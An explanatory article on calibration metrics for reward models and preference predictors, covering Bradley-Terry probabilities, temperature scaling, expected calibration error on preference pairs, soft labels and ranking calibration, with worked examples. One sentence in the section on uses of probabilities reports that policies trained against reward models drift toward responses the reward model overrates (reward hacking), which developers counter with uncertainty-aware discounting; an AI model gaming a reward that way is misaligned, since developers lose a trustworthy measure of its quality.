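# Calibration metrics for probabilistic preference predictors: expected calibration error, ranking scores and how to combine them

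## Preference predictors and the probabilities they output

A preference predictor is a model that takes a prompt and two candidate responses and gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Most preference predictors are reward models, which give each response a number called a reward. The difference between the two rewards determines the probability. AI developers fit reward models to human judgements, then use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write responses that earn high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher reward to the response that people preferred. Several techniques also use the probability itself and need it to be calibrated, which means that when the model gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should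 prefer it about 70% of the time.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Each record of preference data contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred (the "chosen" one) and which they did not (the "rejected" one). Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that giving single responses fine-grained scores takes more labour than comparing two responses, and requires precise scoring instructions.

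*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. These pairs overlap, since each response appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, so they instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together. The overlap also matters in testing, because 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgements.

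To build the reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They turn two of these numbers into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2.0 gives 88% and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1.0 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

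One model of annotators assumes that their liking for a response on each occasion equals its reward plus random noise, and that they pick whichever response they like more. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly from this model if the noise always has a standard Gumbel distribution. Real annotators need not behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the rule a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

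Training consists of adjusting the model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the model's parameters move in whatever direction lowers the average. In the example above the loss is 0.31 if people did prefer A, and 1.31 if they preferred B. A model that gave every pair 50% would have a loss of 0.69 throughout. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the reward gap as its input.

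### What the data pins down and what it leaves free

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all rewards does not change the probability. Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 give 73%, just as 2.0 and 1.0 do. Ouyang and colleagues used this property to shift their rewards so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero. Xu and colleagues stress that the constant can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A response with a reward of 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

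Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant other than 1 preserves the order of the responses but changes every preference probability except those at exactly 50%. Doubling rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the probability from 73% to 88%, while halving the original rewards lowers it to 62%. The Bradley-Terry model holds the size of the noise fixed, and rewards are in effect measured relative to that noise, so scaling them up implies that annotators are more consistent. Fang and colleagues show that in a model that also learns the size of the noise, multiplying rewards and noise by the same positive constant leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

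The standard accuracy measure depends only on the order in which a predictor ranks two responses, not on the scale of its probabilities. In RLHF work it is called the win rate, and it is the share of test pairs on which the predictor gives the response people preferred a probability above 50%. A predictor that gives 51% to every preferred response therefore has a win rate of 100%, and so does one that gives 99%. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study that compares methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models, counts a tie as a miss. "Win rate" is also commonly used, for example by Ouyang and colleagues, for how often people prefer one language model's responses to another's.

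### One prediction, two orders

For any pair, the probability that people prefer B to A is one minus the probability that they prefer A to B. If the predictor gives 73% in one order, it must give 27% in the other. This property, called antisymmetry, distinguishes preferences from most yes-or-no predictions. A spam filter can block a good message or let a bad one through, and one can count these two kinds of mistake separately. A preference predictor has no positive and negative class, because the order in which the two responses are stored is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* treats each pair as equivalent to its flipped copy with the opposite label.

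A Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies antisymmetry automatically, since it scores each response separately and then subtracts one score from the other. Some predictors read both responses at once and output a preference directly, so the order of the responses can affect the output. Xu and colleagues train such a model on every pair in both orders. At test time they also run it in both orders, subtract the second output from the first and halve the result. Raw outputs of +1.2 in the first order and −0.6 in the second would give a corrected gap of 0.9.

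### Refitting the scale

The scale of the rewards affects the probabilities but not the order, so a developer can correct it after training. Temperature scaling does this with one positive constant, the temperature T, and leaves the reward model unchanged. The developer replaces σ(gap) with σ(gap / T) and chooses the T that minimises the log loss (the same quantity as the training loss) on pairs the model has not seen. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%.

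Suppose a reward model produces a score gap of 2.0 on every held-out pair, and so gives an 88% probability that people will prefer the higher-scored response, but they prefer it in only 73% of pairs. The best temperature is 2, because 2.0 / 2 = 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 73%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the average log loss from 0.66 to 0.58, but raising it further to 4 increases the loss to 0.61. The win rate is 73% at all three temperatures.

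A model can need this repair even though training already minimised the same loss. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation from image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made the method popular. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, log loss on the test set got worse during the last stage of training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether stated probabilities vary too much or too little. A best-fitting temperature different from 1 is a sign that they do.

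Fitting a temperature to a reward model requires little more than a few thousand spare pairs. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, fitted a separate temperature for each of 60 reward models on 11,026 pairs, then measured the predictions on 11,535 others that shared no prompts with the first set. Their standard Bradley-Terry models had a win rate of 73.6% and a log loss of 0.514. With a small sample, the model may happen to get every held-out pair right, in which case the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes a certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

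Platt scaling, a more general method, fits two numbers and outputs σ(a × gap + b). The multiplier a has the same effect as the temperature. The offset b shifts all predictions in one direction, which makes sense for a spam filter that consistently overestimates the chance of spam, but not for preferences. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a gap of −0.3, the formula gives 55% in one order and 69% in the other, so each response is the likely favourite in one of the two orders. Fitting Platt scaling to pairs in both orders fixes this, because the loss is then the same for b as for −b and its minimum lies at b = 0 (again the author's own calculation), which reduces the method to temperature scaling.

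### Disagreement and ignorance

A probability of 50% can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the first with a fair coin, whose landing nobody can predict however long they study it. For the second, it uses a person who knows no Swahili and is equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle.

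Preference data has large aleatoric uncertainty. People differ in taste, and the same person may waver between two similar responses. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Such disagreement limits the accuracy of any predictor. Assuming the contractors' verdicts on each pair are independent draws, even a predictor given the true share of votes for every pair would match a single contractor's verdict between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs (author's calculation).

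The Bradley-Terry probability expresses the aleatoric part. As *RewardUQ* sets out, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one definite reward and that all the randomness comes from how an annotator chooses between two responses given their rewards. A probability of 73% means that about 73 in 100 such choices would go to A if the rewards are right. It doesn't show whether they are right, since models trained on ten pairs and on a million pairs can both output 73%.

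Estimating the epistemic part takes more than one prediction, and one option is to train several reward models and compare them. If two models give 90% and 50% for the same pair, their average is 70% and the variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the models and is epistemic, and the other 0.17 is the average randomness within each model. If both models had given 70%, the average and the total variance would not change, but the epistemic part would be zero. (The decomposition is standard, and the numbers are illustrative.) Many uncertainty-aware reward models report the epistemic part as confidence bounds, a lower and an upper limit around each reward.

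The way developers prepare the data obscures even the aleatoric uncertainty. Fang and colleagues note that developers usually reduce split votes to one majority label, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote. Training on the vote shares keeps that information, but a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only with a smaller reward gap. It therefore gives a probability near 50% both for two bland responses that nobody can tell apart and for two responses that divide annotators into opposed camps.

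### What the probabilities are for

Developers can use a predictor's uncertainty to decide which pairs to pay annotators to label. The promising pairs are those where the model lacks knowledge, since it learns little from a label on a pair that splits people evenly. Developers can also use uncertainty when training the language model. Training a language model to earn high rewards leads it to responses that the reward model overrates, and developers try to limit this by lowering or discarding rewards that look doubtful. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) accounts for disagreement both among several models and among annotators.

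A third use is to pass hard cases to a slower and better judge. Xu and colleagues let a fast preference predictor handle most pairs and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They choose which pairs to send by epistemic uncertainty alone, on the grounds that a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but cannot remove real disagreement. Their predictor also divides each pair's gap by a factor that grows with the pair's distance from the training data, so each pair in effect has its own temperature.

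Simpler schemes treat a small reward gap as a sign of doubt, so they depend directly on the scale of the rewards. For example, a rule might send a pair to the judge whenever the favoured response has less than a 60% predicted chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.3 gives a 57% chance, so the pair goes to the judge. Doubling all the rewards raises that chance to 65%, and the pair stays with the reward model even though the win rate has not changed.

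## What it means for a preference probability to be calibrated

A preference predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies that follow. *RewardUQ* gives the exact condition:

P(Y = 1 | the predictor gives p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Y is 1 if response A wins the comparison and 0 if response B wins. The predicted probability must match A's actual win rate at every value the predictor uses. If A wins only 60% of the pairs where the predictor gives it a 70% chance, the predictor is overconfident at that level, and if A wins 80% of them, it is underconfident.

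### Groups of pairs, not single pairs

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. A single comparison ends with a win for either A or B, and both results are compatible with a prediction of 70%.

Suppose a reward model gives every response the same reward, so that every preference probability is 50%. *RewardUQ* measures calibration on a symmetrised test set, which contains every pair in both orders with opposite labels. The response listed first therefore wins exactly half the time, and this predictor is perfectly calibrated whatever the data. A spam filter that always gave the same probability would be calibrated only if that probability matched the overall share of spam, but for preferences the symmetry fixes the share at 50%. The predictor is still useless, and its win rate is zero if ties count as misses.

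Suppose a predictor gives A a 70% chance in each of 1,000 pairs. A's true chance is 50% in 500 of them and 90% in the other 500, so every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. The predictor is still calibrated, because A can expect 250 wins in the first group and 450 in the second, which is 700 out of 1,000.

A better predictor would give 50% to the toss-ups and 90% to the clear cases. It is also calibrated and, unlike the constant 70%, would help a developer decide which pairs to send to a slower judge. Merging groups of pairs and giving every pair in the merged group the group's average rate preserves calibration, so there are always many calibrated predictors for the same data, from the fully informed one to the constant 50%. They differ in discrimination, or how well they separate cases with different outcomes.

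The cruder predictor's calibration also depends on the mix of pairs. With 750 toss-ups and 250 clear cases, A is expected to win only 600, so the same 70% predictions are now overconfident by 10 points. The predictor that gives 50% and 90% stays calibrated in any mix of these pairs.

### The event behind the probability

Calibration compares a predicted probability with how often an event occurs, and preference data allows several choices of event. The most immediate is the recorded label, however it was produced. *RewardUQ* selects its settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback, and reports its results on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. A predictor calibrated on UltraFeedback is therefore calibrated for an AI system's judgments, and may not be calibrated for people's choices.

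The probability could also refer to the choice of a randomly selected annotator. A prediction of 60% then means that 60% of annotators would choose A, at least on average over the pairs that receive this prediction. This is the natural interpretation if the aim is to represent what people want, and researchers can test it directly with a dataset that records one random annotator's choice for each pair.

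Some benchmarks instead record which answer is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on RewardBench 2, which in most of its categories offers four responses to each prompt and marks one as correct. Whether a solution to a maths problem is correct does not depend on who reads it. If 75% of annotators pick the correct solution over a wrong one on each problem in a set, a predictor that always gives the correct solution a probability of 75% is calibrated to the annotators' choices. It is underconfident about correctness, because the solution it favours is always correct, and no adjustment can make it calibrated for both.

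### What majority labels do to a truthful predictor

The choice of event matters most when several annotators judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority verdict. Suppose that on each of 1,000 pairs, 60% of all annotators would prefer A and the rest B. A predictor that matches these shares gives A a probability of 60% on every pair. If the dataset records the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator per pair, A wins about 600 pairs and the predictor is calibrated. If it records the majority preference among all annotators, A wins all 1,000 and the predictor looks underconfident by 40 percentage points.

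Real datasets lie between these extremes, because their majorities come from a handful of votes. The table assumes that annotators vote independently (author's calculation).

| Votes behind each label | Pairs labelled as a win for A | Apparent underconfidence of a 60% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 points |
| 3 | 65% | 5 points |
| 5 | 68% | 8 points |
| 25 | 85% | 25 points |
| The whole population | 100% | 40 points |

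Collecting more votes per pair makes the mismatch worse here, although it ordinarily improves a dataset. Refitting the temperature on the five-vote labels would give a value of about 0.53 and move the prediction from 60% to 68%. The refitted predictor gives the correct probability that a majority of a five-person panel would prefer A, but anyone who reads its output as the share of people who prefer A will overestimate how much people agree.

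Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this objection about classifiers in general in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, arguing that calibration to the majority label is theoretically problematic wherever people inherently disagree. They demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset with many human judgements of each item. They propose comparing the predicted probabilities with the human judgements item by item, to check whether the two agree on the frequency of each class, the ranking of the classes, and entropy, which measures how evenly the votes are spread.

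Split votes are common in preference data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of votes that went to the majority option in four datasets: 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2, 76% in PersonalLLM (where the voters are reward models) and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. Shares from small panels are hard to interpret because some votes agree by chance. Four annotators who tossed coins would produce an average majority share of 69% (author's calculation). MultiPref has four votes per pair, but its share is lower than 69%, which independent votes on an unselected set of pairs could not produce.

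### Keeping the vote shares

The obvious remedy is to keep the vote share as a "soft" label between 0 and 1. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, adapts the usual summary of miscalibration to such labels. That summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. SMECE replaces the observed frequency in each bin with the average soft label:

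SMECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − average soft label|

The two measures are identical when every label is 0 or 1. If every prediction equals its soft label, SMECE is exactly zero, even in a small sample.

Leznik's simulations show that, without soft labels, an overconfident model can get a lower ECE than a truthful one. Each case has a number x, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and a known true probability σ(2x), so 2x acts as the reward gap. The hard label is 1 whenever x is at least zero, which is the label a very large panel would produce by majority vote. The truthful model outputs σ(2x), and the overconfident model outputs σ(6x), which triples every gap. On 5,000 cases, the truthful model had an ECE of 0.116 and the overconfident model 0.040. Their SMECE values were zero and about 0.076, respectively.

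Increasing the sample from 500 to 10,000 cases left the truthful model's average ECE at 0.115 and only reduced its variation from run to run. In a separate set of 1,000 simulated datasets, the overconfident model had the lower ECE every time. The distortion was greatest where the true probabilities were closest to 50%. When Leznik replaced σ(2x) with the flatter σ(0.5x), the truthful model's ECE rose to 0.329, worse than the 0.256 of a model that output random numbers.

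Leznik also concludes, too broadly, that ECE favours overconfidence whenever it compares probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes. His example compares predictions of 51% and 99% when the true probability is 51%. The average distance from the individual labels is slightly smaller for the 99% prediction (Leznik calculates 0.490 against 0.500). But ECE averages the labels in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, so over many such cases the 51% prediction has a gap of zero and the 99% prediction a gap of 48 points. Leznik accepts elsewhere that if each label is a random draw with the true probability, the truthful model's ECE tends to zero as the sample grows. The error that remains in large samples comes from replacing each probability with a majority verdict.

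A preference dataset with one vote per pair supports a fair but noisy test of calibration to annotators' choices, provided that each annotator is a random member of the population of interest. If a pair has several votes, an evaluator can use the share of votes for each option or pick one vote at random, but should not use the majority vote.

SMECE averages over bins, so, like ordinary calibration, it can miss errors in individual predictions that cancel out. The predictor that gives 70% to both toss-ups and clear cases has a SMECE of zero, because the average soft label in its only bin is 70%.

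### Matching the annotators on every pair

Halpern and colleagues propose a criterion that closes this gap. They want to represent disagreement among people with a small set of reward functions, each standing for one coherent point of view. The functions have weights that add up to 1. The predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that give A the higher reward. If three of five equally weighted functions give A the higher reward, the predicted share is 60%.

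Such a set of functions looks just like the ensembles of reward models that developers train to estimate epistemic uncertainty. But here disagreement between the functions represents disagreement among people, so it should remain however much data there is.

The set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if

average of (predicted share − true share of annotators)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that a base language model writes for them. The subtraction takes place on each pair before any averaging, so an overestimate on one pair cannot cancel an underestimate on another. The constant 70% prediction is off by 0.2 on every toss-up and every clear case, which gives an error of 0.04, while its ordinary calibration error is zero.

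For any predictor, the pairwise error is the average squared calibration gap plus the average variance of the true shares among pairs that receive the same prediction. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.04. A pairwise error of zero therefore guarantees ordinary calibration to a random annotator's choice, but a predictor with ordinary calibration can still have a large pairwise error. Halpern and colleagues use "calibration" for the stricter requirement that the probability be right on every pair.

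That requirement is harder to test because nobody observes the true share. Halpern and colleagues prove that estimating it from a few votes adds a constant to the expected error. On a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40, the constant is 0.24 divided by the number of votes, so even a perfect predictor would show an error of 0.06 with four votes and 0.24 with one. The constant is the same on average for every predictor tested on the same data, so comparisons between predictors remain valid, but the absolute figure overstates the error. With n ≥ 2 independent votes on a pair, an evaluator can remove this bias by subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share (author's derivation). SMECE doesn't need this correction in large samples because the noise in individual vote shares averages out within each bin.

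A small set of reward functions can come close to the annotators' shares. If we draw k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a separate function, the expected error is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 functions must have an error of 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can in general find a set that matches the shares exactly (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with all the true shares known. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the previous ones leave.

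In their experiments, sets of two to four such models, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had a lower error on unseen prompts than any single deterministic reward function could achieve. This comparison is lenient because a deterministic function always predicts 0% or 100%, so its squared error on a 60–40 pair is at least 0.16. A single Bradley-Terry model that gives 60% on the same pair has an error of zero. The result therefore shows that a set of models represents divided preferences better than one deterministic function does, but not that it does so better than a single well-fitted probabilistic model.

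### More than two responses

Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses. Even perfect pairwise probabilities are not enough for this because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from pairwise data how often people would rank each member of a larger set first. Thies and colleagues work out what calibration means in this setting.

Their predictor gives a probability to every possible order of a set of items. Three items have 6 orders and five items have 120. A reward model can supply these probabilities through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two items to any number. The Plackett–Luce model fills first place by drawing an item at random, with each item's chance proportional to e raised to its reward. It then removes that item and draws again for second place, and so on.

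The strongest condition is full-ranking calibration. Among all cases where the predictor gives the same probability distribution over the possible orders, each order must occur as often as predicted. Sub-ranking calibration applies the same test to the relative order of a smaller set of k items. With k = 2, it is the ordinary calibration of preference probabilities, required separately for each pair of items. Top-k calibration covers which items take the first k places and in what order, so with k = 1 it covers only how often each item comes first.

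The phrase "the same probabilities to the whole list" matters because pooling different forecasts can make the probability of one outcome look right when it isn't. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with two weather forecasts, one of 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and the other of 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. If the two forecasts are equally common, and it rains on 20% of days with the first and 40% of days with the second, then it rains on 30% of these days overall, which matches the forecast. A stricter test checks each forecast separately and finds that the rain probability is wrong in both. With only two outcomes the distinction disappears, because the probability that A wins fixes the probability that B wins.

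Full-ranking calibration implies sub-ranking and top-k calibration for every k. The reverse does not hold. In a three-item counterexample from Thies and colleagues, all six orders are equally likely, but the predictor favours two of them.

| Order | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Item 1 comes before item 2 in three of the orders: 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2. Their predicted probabilities are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 1/2, the true probability. Adding the same way also gives 1/2 for item 1 against item 3 and for item 2 against item 3. Every pairwise probability is therefore correct, even though the predictor gives two of the orders twice their true probability and the other four half of theirs.

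The errors cancel because reversing an order reverses the result for every pair of items. If an order and its reverse are equally probable, they add the same amount to the probability that item 1 beats item 2 as to the probability that item 2 beats item 1, and the same holds for every other pair. Shifting probability equally from one order and its reverse to another order and its reverse therefore leaves every pairwise probability unchanged.

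The mistake would affect a choice of the best response. The predictor puts items 1 and 3 first with a probability of 5/12 each and item 2 with a probability of only 1/6, when each actually comes first a third of the time (author's calculation). A Plackett–Luce reward model could not make this mistake, since pairwise probabilities of 50% imply equal rewards, and equal rewards make all six orders equally likely. But it can make the opposite mistake. If people really are divided as in the right-hand column, with one camp at each extreme and item 2 as the compromise, the reward model would get every pair right at 50% and still predict that item 2 comes first a third of the time, twice its true rate. Detecting this error takes rankings, or choices of the best item from three or more, because no number of pairwise votes would reveal it. Rankings like those that OpenAI's contractors gave for InstructGPT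 contain this information, but training on separate pairs discards it.

Correct probabilities for first place do not guarantee correct probabilities for pairs either. In another of Thies and colleagues' examples, all six orders are again equally likely, but the predictor gives probability 1/3 to each of the orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; and 3, 1, 2, and zero to the rest. It correctly gives each item a 1/3 chance of coming first, but it gives item 1 a 2/3 chance of beating item 2 instead of 1/2. Top-k calibration is equivalent to the full condition only when it covers every place but the last, because those places determine which item comes last.

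The gap between calibration on pairs and calibration on whole rankings also appears in real data. Thies and colleagues tested several ranking methods on survey respondents' rankings of six German political parties and on film ratings. A method that trained a separate classifier for each pair of items was the best calibrated on pairs, but combining its pairwise probabilities into a Plackett–Luce model of whole rankings produced a poorly calibrated model.

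They recommend testing pairs first, then triples and longer rankings. An ECE above about 0.1 on pairs shows that the predictor is not calibrated on longer rankings, because calibration on longer rankings would imply calibration on pairs. A low ECE on pairs doesn't show whether the predictor is calibrated on longer rankings. A low ECE on long rankings is also weak evidence of calibration. With hundreds of possible orders, most predicted probabilities are tiny, so the absolute gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies stay close to zero however poor the predictions are.

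## Expected calibration error computed on preference pairs

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses miscalibration into one number. *RewardUQ* defines it as

ECE = average over p of |P(Y = 1 | the predictor gives p) − p|

where Y is 1 if the first-listed response wins, and each probability p counts in proportion to how often the predictor uses it. An ECE of 0.06 means that the stated probabilities miss the observed frequencies by 6 percentage points on average. Because of the absolute value, overconfidence at one level cannot cancel underconfidence at another.

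A test set doesn't allow this calculation directly, because a reward model hardly ever gives exactly the same probability to two pairs. If a prediction of 71.3% occurs once, the observed frequency at 71.3% is either 0% or 100%. Evaluators therefore sort the predictions into bins and treat each bin as a group:

ECE ≈ sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

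### A worked example

Suppose a reward model makes the following predictions on ten pairs, whose two responses come in arbitrary order. (The example and all calculations on it are the author's.)

| Pair | Probability that A wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | A |
| 2 | 40% | B |
| 3 | 60% | B |
| 4 | 35% | A |
| 5 | 70% | A |
| 6 | 20% | B |
| 7 | 90% | A |
| 8 | 90% | B |
| 9 | 5% | B |
| 10 | 95% | A |

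The model assigns the higher probability to the winner in seven of the ten pairs, so its win rate is 70%. The calculation below uses four bins of equal width.

| Bin | Pairs in it | Average prediction | Share won by A | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 6, 9 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 points | 2.5 |
| 25–50% | 2, 4 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5 points | 2.5 |
| 50–75% | 1, 3, 5 | 61.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 points | 1.5 |
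| 75–100% | 7, 8, 10 | 91.7% | 66.7% | 25.0 points | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to 14 points, so the ECE is 0.14. More than half of it comes from the top bin, where the model gave A an average probability of 92% but A lost one of the three pairs. Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, but enough to show what happens when the order of the responses changes.

### Reading a reliability diagram

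A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The diagram also shows whether each bin's predictions are too high or too low on average, which ECE discards. It doesn't show how many predictions a bin contains unless the designer adds this, as *RewardUQ* does by shading fuller bins more strongly.

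On a reliability diagram for preference pairs, overconfidence makes the curve too flat through the middle, above the diagonal on the left half and below it on the right. For example, if the predictor gives the favoured response a 90% chance of winning but that response wins only 80% of the time, the other response gets 10% and wins 20% of the time. The first point lies below the diagonal and the second lies above it. Underconfidence produces an S-shaped curve that is too steep in the middle.

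A reward model whose gaps are all twice as large as they should be gives an overconfident curve of this kind. The model predicts 73% where the true frequency is 62%, 88% where it is 73%, and 98% where it is 88% (author's calculation). The curve meets the diagonal at 50% and at both ends, so the error is largest at intermediate confidence.

*RewardUQ* notes that when a preference predictor is tested on every pair in both orders, its reliability diagram is symmetric about the point where both axes equal 50%. The left half is the right half turned upside down, so it adds no information. The symmetry also means that the points can't all lie below the diagonal, as they can for a spam filter that consistently overestimates the chance of spam.

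### When the preferred response always comes first

The obvious code for a preference dataset computes the probability that people prefer the chosen response to the rejected one, and compares it with the label. But the label is now 1 for every pair. The observed frequency in every bin is 100%, whatever the predictor does, and the gap in each bin is 100% minus the average prediction. Adding up the weighted gaps gives

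"ECE" = 1 − average probability given to the preferred response

In the example, the model gives the ten preferred responses probabilities of 55%, 60%, 40%, 35%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 10%, 95% and 95%, which average 63%. The formula therefore gives 0.37, compared with 0.14 earlier for the same model and comparisons. The number of bins does not affect this result. On a reliability diagram, every point would lie along the top edge.

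This quantity rewards overconfidence, so it is not a calibration error. Suppose a predictor ranks the preferred response higher in 70% of pairs. If it always assigns 70% to the response it ranks higher, it is perfectly calibrated. The preferred response then gets 70% in seven pairs out of ten and 30% in the other three, an average of 58%, so the formula returns 0.42. If the predictor assigns 90% instead, it is overconfident by 20 points, but the formula returns 0.34. If it assigns 100%, the formula returns 0.30, the lowest value for a predictor with this accuracy that assigns the same probability to every response it ranks higher. Tuning a reward model to minimise this quantity would therefore make its probabilities worse.

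*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes the problem in a slightly different form. It starts from the usual formula for classifiers, which compares confidence with accuracy, the share of predictions in a bin that are correct. If the evaluator uses the preferred response's probability as the confidence, every prediction above 50% is correct by definition and every prediction below 50% is wrong.

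The result is even less informative than in the first version. The gap is 10 points both when the model is right and gives the winner 90%, where accuracy is 100%, and when it is wrong and gives the winner 10%, where accuracy is 0%. As long as no bin straddles 50%, the total is one minus the average probability of the response the model favours. That is 0.24 in the example, and it would be the same if the model had picked the wrong response in all ten pairs (author's derivation).

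### Testing both orders

Shen and colleagues address this with a symmetrised test set, in which each pair appears in both orders, so the ten pairs in the example become twenty entries. The label is 1 when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second. *RewardUQ* later adopted the same approach.

| Bin | Entries | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
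| 0–25% | 5 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 25–50% | 5 | 38% | 40% | 2 points |
| 50–75% | 5 | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| 75–100% | 5 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Each bin holds a quarter of the entries, so the ECE is (10 + 2 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. The diagram now shows the flattened curve of an overconfident predictor.

An older method gives the same ECE without doubling the data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) treats the two responses as two classes, takes the larger of their two probabilities as the model's confidence, and compares this confidence with how often the favoured response wins. In the example, five pairs have a confidence between 50% and 75%, with an average of 62%, and the favoured response wins in three of them. The other five have an average confidence of 90%, and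 the favoured response wins in four. Each group holds half the pairs, so the ECE is half of 2 points plus half of 10 points, which is again 6 points.

Shen and colleagues state that the two methods give the same overall ECE. The reason is that the two entries for each pair have equal and opposite errors. Let c be the probability of the favoured response, and let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The symmetrised set contains one entry with prediction c and label y, and another with prediction 1 − c and label 1 − y. Their errors are

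y − c and (1 − y) − (1 − c) = −(y − c)

Suppose that k of the n pairs have a confidence between 75% and 100%. The entries for the less favoured responses in these pairs then fall between 0% and 25%. The average errors in the two bins have opposite signs but the same size, so the gap is the same in both. Each bin holds k of the 2n entries, so together they give this gap a weight of 2k/2n = k/n, the same weight these pairs have when the evaluator looks only at the favoured response.

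The argument holds only if every bin above 50% has a mirror image below it and 50% is an edge between bins. If an evaluator divided the symmetrised example into two bins, 0–75% and 75–100%, the lower bin would mix entries in which the model overestimates a response's chances with entries in which it underestimates them. Some of these errors would cancel, and the ECE would fall from 0.06 to 0.05. Equal-width bins always mirror each other, except for predictions exactly on an edge, but 50% is an edge only if the number of bins is even.

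Another fix is to shuffle the order of each pair at random. This avoids labels that are always 1, but the result depends on the shuffle. The arbitrary order in the first table gave 0.14, and another order would give a different number. With mirrored bins, the symmetrised ECE is never higher than the ECE from any single order of the same pairs, because it pools the errors from each bin and its mirror before taking the absolute value (author's derivation). The doubled set still contains only ten comparisons, so an evaluator estimating the margin of error must count pairs, not entries.

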